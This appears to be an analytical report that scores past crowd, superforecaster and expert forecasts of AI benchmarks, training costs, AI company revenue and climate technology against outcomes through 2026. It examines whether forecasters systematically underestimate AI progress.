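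Share prices already include investors' expectations, so if AI had progressed exactly as the market assumed in 2021 and 2022, it would not have raised Alphabet's share price further, however useful the technology became. In a submission to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2026) about technology shares, a forecaster wrote that inflation may keep interest rates high and that prices already reflect much of the expected good news. Forecasting a share price well requires knowing how AI will do relative to the market's expectations, which is a different skill from forecasting AI progress itself.

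The choice of resolution date also mattered a great deal. The median forecast for Alphabet's value in February 2023 was $1.84 trillion, implying growth of about 12% a year, but the outcome was $1.05 trillion. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which tech company will be the first to reach a market cap* (2022) puts the company's value in January 2022 at $1.9 trillion, unadjusted for inflation. If the question had resolved then, the forecast would have looked about right.

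Forecasters made smaller errors on questions that depended less on the level of share prices. Metaculus' *What will the combined sector weighting of Information Technology and Communications be* (2020) shows a median forecast of 39.18% for the sectors' S&P 500 weight in June 2021, and the outcome was 39.16%. This weight is a ratio, so a fall in the whole market largely cancels out. Forecasters expected software's share of US GDP to be 3.29% in the third quarter of 2022, and it was 3.13%.

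### Did AI advance on tests but not in the world?

Prieto notes that his results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and real-world effects lag behind. But he doubts whether the other categories measured those effects. The list of the 500 fastest supercomputers consists mostly of machines that run numerical simulations, and some near the top had no graphics processors, the chips developers usually use to train AI. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

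The largest error was on graphics performance per dollar. Forecasters expected a score of about 69 for January 2022, and the actual score was 23. In a discussion below his post, Prieto attributed the error to pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners, which had temporarily raised chip prices. He was about 80% confident that the crowd had underpredicted benchmarks, and thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker.

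A later set of Metaculus forecasts, about data series from Our World in Data, suggests that his doubt about supercomputers was justified. The forecasters expected the fastest supercomputer of 2025 to be more than twice as fast as it was. Yet their median forecasts for the computation used in the largest AI training run were too low by a factor of seven or more. Both quantities measure computing power, but only the second tracks what AI companies were doing.

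The economic question closest to real-world use was about automation in US occupations. Forecasters expected an index of this automation to rise by 1.75 between December 2020 and January 2022. It rose by 1.31, near the middle of a very wide range. This result doesn't suggest that AI had disappointed people at work, but it comes from only one question, covering a year in which few workers had access to a capable language model.

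The early dates limit the whole comparison in the same way, as Prieto points out. The economic questions came too early to reflect much of the spending and revenue that followed the release of ChatGPT. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that in 2021 and 2022 some forecasters who underestimated AI on short-range benchmark questions did not underestimate the technology sector.

### Questions still open and the parallel forecasts

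Prieto's analysis left 42 questions without a clear answer, and no later scoring of them appears to be public. Several economic ones remain open. The median forecast for Metaculus' *What will Alphabet Inc.'s market capitalisation be at market close on 2026-12-14* (2020) is $3.02 trillion in 2020 dollars, and a question about an index of image recognition scores is due to resolve on the same day. Both will be a poor test of what forecasters believed in 2021, because Metaculus let users update these forecasts until February 2025.

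Metaculus' *What will the combined sector weighting of Information Technology and Communications be* (2021) is more useful in this respect, since forecasting closed in April 2021. The median forecast for January 2030 was 47.1%, well above the 38.35% recorded in January 2022. Metaculus' *What percent will software and information services contribute to US GDP* shows a median of 6.13% for late 2030, nearly twice the share in 2022. In FRED's *Value Added by Industry*, the broader information sector rose only from 5.5% of GDP in late 2024 to 5.6% a year later. If the share of software and information services is growing at a similar pace, the 6.13% forecast is much too high.

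Prieto did not expect the benchmark bias to last, because he thought forecasters had probably learned from it. The AI Digest survey about 2025 is consistent with this. Epoch AI found that the survey's median forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks, although the forecasters were a different group from those in the tournament.

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to run the tournament with the same questions at the same time as Metaculus. Metaculus's rules barred participants from entering both. Comparing the two crowds could show whether the pattern was specific to Metaculus users, but not whether it came from events that surprised everyone. Prieto left the Hypermind forecasts out of his analysis, and nobody appears to have published scores for them.

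## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Metaculus crowd underpredicted benchmark scores over six months and a year, but not over two years. In a 2022 tournament, participants forecast AI results two to three years ahead, and there the superforecasters' predictions were far too low. Participants also forecast spending on AI training and the progress of climate technology, so we can check whether they underestimated technology in general.

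The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament to study existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run questions is correlated with particular views about the long run. So far it has found no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

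### Participants, stages and prizes

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) and some other early posts swap the two numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the number of questions at 59. Many required forecasts for several dates, such as 2024, 2030 and 2050, which is probably why the institute counts 172.

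Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way, and each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments.

Prizes for accuracy cover only the questions about 2024 and 2030, because few people would work hard now for a prize in 2050. For questions about later years, the organisers instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Even so, few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues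 suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

According to a reader's comment below the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about advanced AI is common, so the group may have been more inclined than most experts to expect fast progress. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the AI questions about computing, and only five or six of those experts worked on AI.

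Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Results on AI benchmarks

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. They concerned AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Three were about language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

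The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group gave to what happened. For a test score, this is most naturally read as the probability of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the probability of the exact score would be close to zero. For example, if a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the best score will be above 60% and a 5% chance that it will be above 80%, and the best score is 70%, she gave the outcome a probability of about 15%. On this reading, the published figure is 1 minus the actual score's quantile in the forecast, so a low probability means a surprisingly high score.

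| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Quantile position | Domain experts' probability | Quantile position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.91 | 21.4% | 0.79 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.93 | 25% | 0.75 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.80 | 43.5% | 0.57 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.98 | 8.6% | 0.91 |

Both groups underpredicted all four outcomes, the superforecasters by more, though the outcome for QuALITY was close to the middle of the experts' forecast.

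The Olympiad result is the most striking of the four but deserves the least weight. Forecasters were predicting a year, so by mid-2025 the result could count only as an underprediction of AI progress. The 2.3% means only that superforecasters expected a gold medal later, not that they thought one was nearly impossible.

Excluding the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 12.2% and the experts 30%. If the three remaining questions were independent, an unbiased group would average 12.2% or less about 0.8% of the time, and 30% or less about 12% of the time. But better language models raise all three scores together. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, those chances would be 12% and 30%. The true chances lie between these figures, so this is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts were too low, but only weak evidence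 that the experts' were.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had almost identical accuracy, despite the experts' advantage on AI. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### Spending on the largest training run

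One question asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. This is an economic question about inputs, the layer closest to the AI companies. The median superforecaster said $35 million, with a 90% range of roughly $10 million to $70 million. The median expert said $60 million, though about a third of the experts worked in fields such as biosecurity or climate. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the discussions, so debate seems to have made them less accurate on this question.

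Forecasters made most of the low forecasts by applying a modest multiplier to the current cost. Several teams thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. They expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of larger models, and some thought a shortage of training text would keep models small. One team wrote that the "days of 'easy money' may be over", since Meta and Google were cutting costs. Others suspected companies had been spending partly to show off. People with higher forecasts pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money AI might earn.

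Epoch AI's estimates show that the superforecasters were too low. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* reports that Epoch put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $50 million. Epoch used a figure of $60 million for the largest run of 2023. The record cost can't fall, so it was at least $60 million at the end of 2024. The superforecasters' log-ratio error was therefore at least ln(60 ÷ 35), or +0.54, and the experts' was at least zero.

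The final figure was probably higher. Hadshar's comparison of the tournament with an Epoch AI model gives Epoch's range for growth in spending as 34% to 91% a year. After one more year at those rates, spending would grow from $60 million to between $80 million and $115 million, above the superforecasters' range. The superforecasters' error would then be between +0.83 and +1.19, and the experts' between +0.29 and +0.65.

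#### An error about the present

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The median superforecaster's forecast for the end of 2024 was therefore lower than the cost of a model that already existed, or nearly did, when the tournament closed. The log-ratio error splits into two parts:

ln(outcome ÷ forecast) = ln(true start ÷ assumed start) + ln(actual growth ÷ forecast growth).

If the median superforecaster assumed a starting cost of $10 million, as several teams did, when the true figure was about $50 million, the first part is ln 5, or +1.61. A forecast of $35 million then implies growth by a factor of 3.5, but actual growth, from $50 million to between $80 million and $115 million, was only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. The second part is therefore between −0.78 and −0.42. On these rough numbers, the superforecasters overestimated the growth in spending, and their forecast was too low only because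 their starting point was too low.

Someone who doesn't know what a secret project costs may still have good judgment about change, and new information would correct the error without changing that judgment. Such an error may therefore not predict errors on economic questions. Some participants mentioned that the most expensive runs might be secret, but oddly they gave this as a reason for a lower forecast, even though the question covered unreleased models.

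Poor judgment may also explain some of the participants' errors. One commenter on Hadshar's post defended them by saying that they had made their forecasts before ChatGPT, Microsoft's much larger investment in OpenAI and any solid information about GPT-4. Another replied that Microsoft had already invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing.

The median forecast for spending on the largest run in 2030 was about $100 million, and the 95th percentile was $250 million. If spending grew from $60 million in 2023 at the lowest rate in Epoch AI's range, it would reach about $465 million in 2030. A wrong starting point can't explain all of that gap, because the participants also expected growth to slow sharply. Their forecasts for 2024 to 2050 imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

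In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead considered how much large companies could afford, and forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. She became less confident in 2022, after technology companies lost much of their market value. Her figure was more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for 2023, so reasoning from company budgets can produce large errors too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a later comparison with data from 2020 to 2025, which showed that Cotra had nevertheless underestimated yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

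### Computing prices and efficiency

Participants also forecast what the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed on a widely used processor would be at the end of 2024. Hadshar converted their answers into the number of calculations a dollar would buy. The superforecasters' median was 7 × 10¹⁷, with a 90% range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's estimate in 2023 was 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times the median and almost three times the top of the range.

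The errors here also came partly from the starting point, as some participants used old data and unknowingly forecast future prices above current ones. Others argued that progress was getting harder, or that a war over Taiwan could raise prices.

The factor of six is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how one measures a chip's performance and price. Modern AI chips do many more calculations per second when they store each number with fewer digits. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* notes that earlier estimates of the time needed for a tenfold improvement ranged from about 6 to 15 years, depending on the precision used. Our World in Data's *GPU price performance* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers and launch prices, but large companies often pay much less than the list price. Prices can also cause errors in the opposite direction, as they did for the Metaculus crowd when chips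 were scarce.

In a third question, participants forecast how much less computing a developer would need to train a model that matched AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The superforecasters' median implied that the requirement would halve every 1.6 years, but an Epoch AI analysis of past progress found that it had been halving about every nine months. The leaderboard that participants consulted may not show this faster progress. It was last updated in May 2019, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted new entries.

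All three input forecasts look too low, as the benchmark forecasts were. This is some evidence that forecasters' errors reflect a general trait, at least within AI, but ignorance of the current state of the industry would explain much of the pattern.

### The same people were too optimistic about climate technology

The participants overestimated progress on the two climate technologies that the institute highlights, so a general slowness to believe in technological change does not seem to explain why they underpredicted AI progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost more than they expected in 2024, and machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured far less than they expected. The table gives errors as log ratios, with the sign reversed for hydrogen because a lower cost means more progress.

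| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome | Superforecasters' error | Experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI training run | $35 million | $60 million | At least $60 million | At least +0.54 | At least 0 |
| Renewable hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | −0.51 | −0.76 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −3.47 | −4.09 |

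The superforecasters expected air capture plants to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide as they did, and the experts expected 60 times as much.

These results refute the simplest version of the general-trait hypothesis, that forecasters underestimate every new technology. A narrower version, that they underestimate AI in particular, could still be true, because the climate results don't test it.

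The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on all four AI outcomes, on training costs and on both climate technologies. This made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate. It suggests that forecasters' caution may well carry over from one subject to another, even when the direction of their errors changes. But the climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so the pattern could also mean that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field.

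#### Is the difference in the kind of quantity?

A developer can set a record on MATH with one good model, but capturing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide requires companies to raise money, obtain permits, build plants and find someone to pay for the result. A chemist could invent a much better filter and the tonnage might not change for years. In this respect, the climate questions are more like questions about productivity or growth than benchmark questions. If forecasters underestimate what a laboratory can achieve and overestimate how quickly companies adopt it, their forecasts would be too low on benchmarks and too high on the economic effects of AI. Prieto's results roughly fit that pattern.

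Training costs don't fit it as well, since they are a matter of money and the superforecasters still underestimated them. However, a company can decide fairly quickly to spend more on a training run, without waiting for customers to change how they work.

Forecasters may also expect a moderate amount of change everywhere, which would make their forecasts too low for whatever moves fast and too high for whatever moves slowly. For AI, their forecasts would be too low for company revenue and too high for national growth, as the layer hypothesis allows. But any set of forecasts looks somewhat like this in hindsight, because even unbiased forecasts will tend to be too low for the quantities that rose the most. Two climate questions, which the institute highlighted because the errors were large, can't show whether forecasters have this bias.

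### Comparison with two simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

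Many of the 38 questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and the no-change rule does very well on both. It would have done badly on MATH and MMLU, where scores rose a lot. We can therefore learn little from the overall result about whether people or rules forecast AI better, and even less about the direction in which either one errs.

Anyone using the trend rule must also choose a trend. In 2018 OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, while a later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months. If chip prices stayed the same, a $10 million cost would grow in two years to about $1.3 billion at the first rate and $160 million at the second. Both are above the range of $80 million to $115 million derived from Epoch AI's estimates. One team calculated that the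 fast trend implied a run costing at least $200 million in 2021. Because GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million in 2020, the team concluded that the trend had broken. It was right about that trend, but may then have given too little weight to slower growth that was still rapid.

The trend rule should be harder to beat on official economic statistics, because most of them change slowly and have long histories. A panel that underpredicts scores on AI benchmarks could still do worse than the rule on those statistics by expecting too much change.

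### Economic questions due in 2030

Three economic questions will resolve in 2030. They cover labor force participation in the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the share of US GDP from software and information services, and US spending on computer research and development.

The labor question will be the hardest to interpret. OECD (2025) describes job markets as resilient but expects population ageing to cause serious labor shortages. Governments are under pressure to keep older people in work, which could raise participation even if AI displaces some workers. The outcome might then be close to the forecast only because two large effects offset each other.

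Software and information services made up 3.13% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2022. On Metaculus' *What percent of total GDP will software and information services contribute*, the median of 42 forecasters is 5.17% for the third quarter of 2030. To reach that share, the sector would have to outgrow the economy by about 6.5% a year for eight years. The broader information sector's share has recently grown much more slowly than that, so this forecast also looks too high at present. That could change if AI companies' revenue keeps growing quickly and statisticians count most of it in this category.

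Research spending is the closest of the three to the AI companies. If errors depend on the layer of the economy, the participants' forecasts are most likely to have been too low for research spending.

The tournament also asked about explosive growth, defined as world output exceeding its previous annual peak by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median probability was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts. AI specialists tended to predict earlier dates for AI capabilities and give higher probabilities of very fast growth, so the two kinds of forecast are correlated, at least between groups.

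These growth forecasts are too unstable to support fine comparisons. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. The 2100 figures should be at least as high as the 2070 figures, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Analysts have used the tournament's forecasts in models of when transformative AI will arrive, where small differences in assumptions can move the result by decades.

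One capability question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, has the same deadline as the three economic questions. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Once these questions resolve, the institute will have errors on both capability and national economic questions from the same tournament, and it can check whether the participants who were lowest on capability were also lowest on the economy.

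## One-year forecasts of benchmark scores and AI company revenue

The 2022 tournament's questions about national economies don't resolve until 2030, but forecasts of company revenue can be checked much sooner. In late 2024 the AI Digest opened a survey with five questions about benchmarks and one about AI companies' revenue, all for the end of 2025.

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Of the 421 respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but Epoch AI reports that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Ninety percent of respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. General scepticism about AI is therefore unlikely to explain any low forecasts from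 this group.

### Results for 2025

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four kinds of risk from its models, and what share of Americans would tell the polling company Gallup that computers or technology were the country's most important problem. The table omits only the risk ratings. Signed errors are differences in log odds for the four tests with percentage scores, and log ratios for the other rows.

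| Question | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
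| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.64 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | −1.16 |

Four of the five benchmark outcomes were above the median forecast. This is little evidence of bias, because at least four would be above it 19% of the time by chance even if the outcomes were independent. The RE-Bench outcome may be slightly too low, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

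The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, although some of their reasoning was sound. They correctly expected companies to tune their models for such a prominent test. Flawed questions probably don't explain why scores fell short of the forecasts, since the many models that Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems.

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had expected the same gain in log odds from 45%, their error would have been about +0.61 instead of +1.03.

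For each question, between 111 and 149 respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Revenue was the biggest surprise in the survey relative to the respondents' stated uncertainty.

On OpenAI's risk ratings, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the last question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but the final results count it as a yes. Many respondents had doubted that a model could devise a new threat. OpenAI's criteria also allowed a high rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI thinks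 respondents underestimated that possibility.

Respondents expected public concern to rise much more than it did. Some of those who forecast over 5%, which proved too high, thought that AI's effects on jobs would alarm people. That was the closest the survey came to the labor market.

### A new model in the middle of the survey

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was still open. The model's reported FrontierMath score of about 24% was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

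Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among forecasts made before o3 and about 10 points too high among those made afterwards. The overall median of 40% was close to the actual score only because these errors offset each other. If the survey had closed in mid-December, the error on this benchmark would have been about +1.7 in log odds, a larger underprediction than on Cybench.

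The later group may have overshot partly because the measurement changed. OpenAI itself ran the test behind the 24% figure, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

The survey is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for forecasters' ability to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. It shows that a bullish group with very recent information avoided a large bias on most benchmarks but was still far off on revenue.

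### Where the revenue error came from

The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. It combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2024 and $0.1 billion for xAI in November. Epoch AI later put the true end-of-2024 figure at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic.

Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the outcome but still leaves a log-ratio error of +0.46. The median respondent's forecast actually implied slightly more than tripling, since $16 billion is 3.40 times $4.7 billion. Actual growth from the corrected start was 4.75 times. The error then splits into a part from the stale baseline and a part from the growth rate:

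ln(30.4 ÷ 16) = ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) + ln(4.75 ÷ 3.40)

0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33.

The stale baseline explains about half of the error if respondents took $4.7 billion to be the figure for the end of 2024. But the survey page gave the date of OpenAI's figure, so careful respondents could have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. Growth of 3.40 times over 16 months is about 2.5 times a year, which fits the doubling or tripling that respondents described. For anyone who reasoned this way, the whole error of 0.64 came from expecting too little growth. The baseline therefore probably explains between none and half of the median error.

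#### Annualized or full-year revenue

Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole of 2025 instead of annualized revenue. If annualized revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies would have earned about $15 billion over the year. That is close to the median forecast of $16 billion, so this confusion could in principle explain the entire error.

The written explanations suggest otherwise. Of the 33, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to full-year revenue and 22 were vague. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, also pointed out that the starting figures were annualized. Anyone who simply multiplied them by an expected growth factor would have produced an annualized forecast, whatever they thought the term meant. Ajeya Cotra recalled on Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question in this way, but for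 the same reason she decided that it had probably made no difference.

#### Information that respondents already had

The survey page also mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. Binksmith and colleagues noted that this implied annualized revenue above $11.6 billion by December. The implied December figure is about $20 billion if revenue grew by a steady percentage from $3.6 billion in August 2024, and still about $16 billion if it grew in a straight line. The median respondent therefore expected the three companies' combined annualized revenue to be no higher than OpenAI's projection implied for OpenAI alone.

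OpenAI's projection was about right, as the company reached roughly $20 billion, though respondents may have had good reasons to discount a company's projection about itself. Anthropic was the larger surprise, as its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If both companies had started from the corrected figures and grown 3.40 times, OpenAI would have reached $18.7 billion and Anthropic $3.1 billion. Anthropic therefore accounts for most of the error that remains after correcting the baseline.

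Other small groups made similar forecasts. In February 2025, nine members of a Harvard student group answered the same question, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). Their median was $18.2 billion, and they gave only a 25% chance to anything above $26.2 billion.

Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* reports another small crowd's answers to the same survey. The crowd's forecasts were too high for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and about right for OSWorld. Its revenue forecast of $20.6 billion was also too low.

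### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. The graders express each result as a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Measuring progress in calendar time puts benchmark scores and dollar amounts on the same scale.

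Overall, progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. To get this figure, the graders first averaged within each category of prediction, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%.

The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI, $18 billion, was slightly too low. The signed errors are −0.66 in log odds for the benchmark and +0.11 as a log ratio for revenue. The small Metaculus crowd also overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue.

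They also overestimated valuations. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI only reached that value in October. Revenue and market value both measure a company's finances, yet the same people underestimated revenue and overestimated market value for the same company in the same year. Prieto's finding that forecasters slightly overestimated share prices therefore doesn't conflict with the AI Digest result on revenue.

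The gap in valuations did not last. The scenario's authors later wrote in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend, close to the $1 trillion they had depicted for April 2026, and that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion a year by then.

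An aggressive scenario is a poor guide to typical forecasts. Todd notes that *AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Comparing the scenario with outcomes will therefore make them look more prone to overprediction than comparing their full probability distributions would.

### Todd's comparison of groups

In October 2026 Todd scored his own forecasts and those of several groups against what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

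The largest errors were on benchmarks. Todd forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI systems had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026. His error was about +3.5 in log odds, and anyone who forecast a lower score made a larger error. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score was already 53% a year before the deadline.

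Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. The forecasts were too low for both benchmark scores and revenue, but the revenue error was far smaller as of July.

#### Which surveys the forecasts came from

Todd's figures come from different surveys, taken at different times.

- **METR's time horizon.** Todd's figure of three hours for most people's forecasts matches the LEAP survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026.
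- **FrontierMath.** These forecasts are also from LEAP. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, when members were answering the questions in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine. That wave is the most likely source. It had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.
- **Unsolved mathematics.** In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.
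- **Revenue.** Todd names no survey for the superforecasters' $90 billion. He seems to count his own revenue forecast among the five that he made for LEAP, so theirs probably came from LEAP too.

Without the date of the revenue forecast, we can't separate an error about the starting point from an error about growth, although we can for the AI Digest survey. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026, so a forecast of $90 billion made then implied that revenue would triple. The same forecast made the previous summer, when revenue was lower, would have implied faster growth.

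The two sets of FrontierMath forecasts also show how much benchmark errors depend on the choice of panel. Around the start of 2025, the median AI Digest respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of that year. Months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most other forecasters expected even less. An analyst using only the AI Digest survey would find no bias on this benchmark, but one using only the later forecasts would find a very large bias.

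Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. The first mistake could easily affect revenue forecasts too, but the second mostly affects forecasts of test scores, because people usually think of revenue in multiples.

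### Where the 2026 forecasts stand

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. One question is how quickly METR's time horizon will double, and Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies it for a prediction market. The survey closed on 25 January 2026. The organisers do not appear to have published the median forecasts, so nobody outside the project can yet calculate the group's errors.

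You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, 3.5 times the figure at the start of the year. Cotra's median forecast for the December revenue of those two companies and xAI was $110 billion. Revenue had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025, so growth sped up even as the companies became much larger.

The companies themselves seem to have expected less. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected four times or less. If those rates apply to annualized revenue, the two companies' combined total would reach at most about $80 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed that level by August. As in 2025, Anthropic accounted for most of the surprise, reaching a reported $65 billion by the end of July.

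Extending the revenue trend would have worked better. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters wrote that straight-line extrapolation gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026. He found it hard to believe that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by so much with less computing power. By August, Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI.

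Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from how the two companies account for cloud sales. When customers buy access to its models through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. A forecaster could therefore be right about how much customers would spend and still be wrong about the reported revenue.

The table compares the signs of the errors. For forecasts for the end of 2026, the entries are minimum errors because scores and revenue may still rise.

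| Forecasts | Benchmark errors | Revenue error |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025 | Four of five positive, two of them near zero | +0.64 |
| Small Metaculus crowd, for the end of 2025 | Three of five negative | +0.39 |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | −0.66 on SWE-bench Verified | +0.11 (OpenAI only) |
| Superforecasters cited by Todd, for the end of 2026 | Above +1.3 on LiveCodeBench Pro | +0.15 by August |

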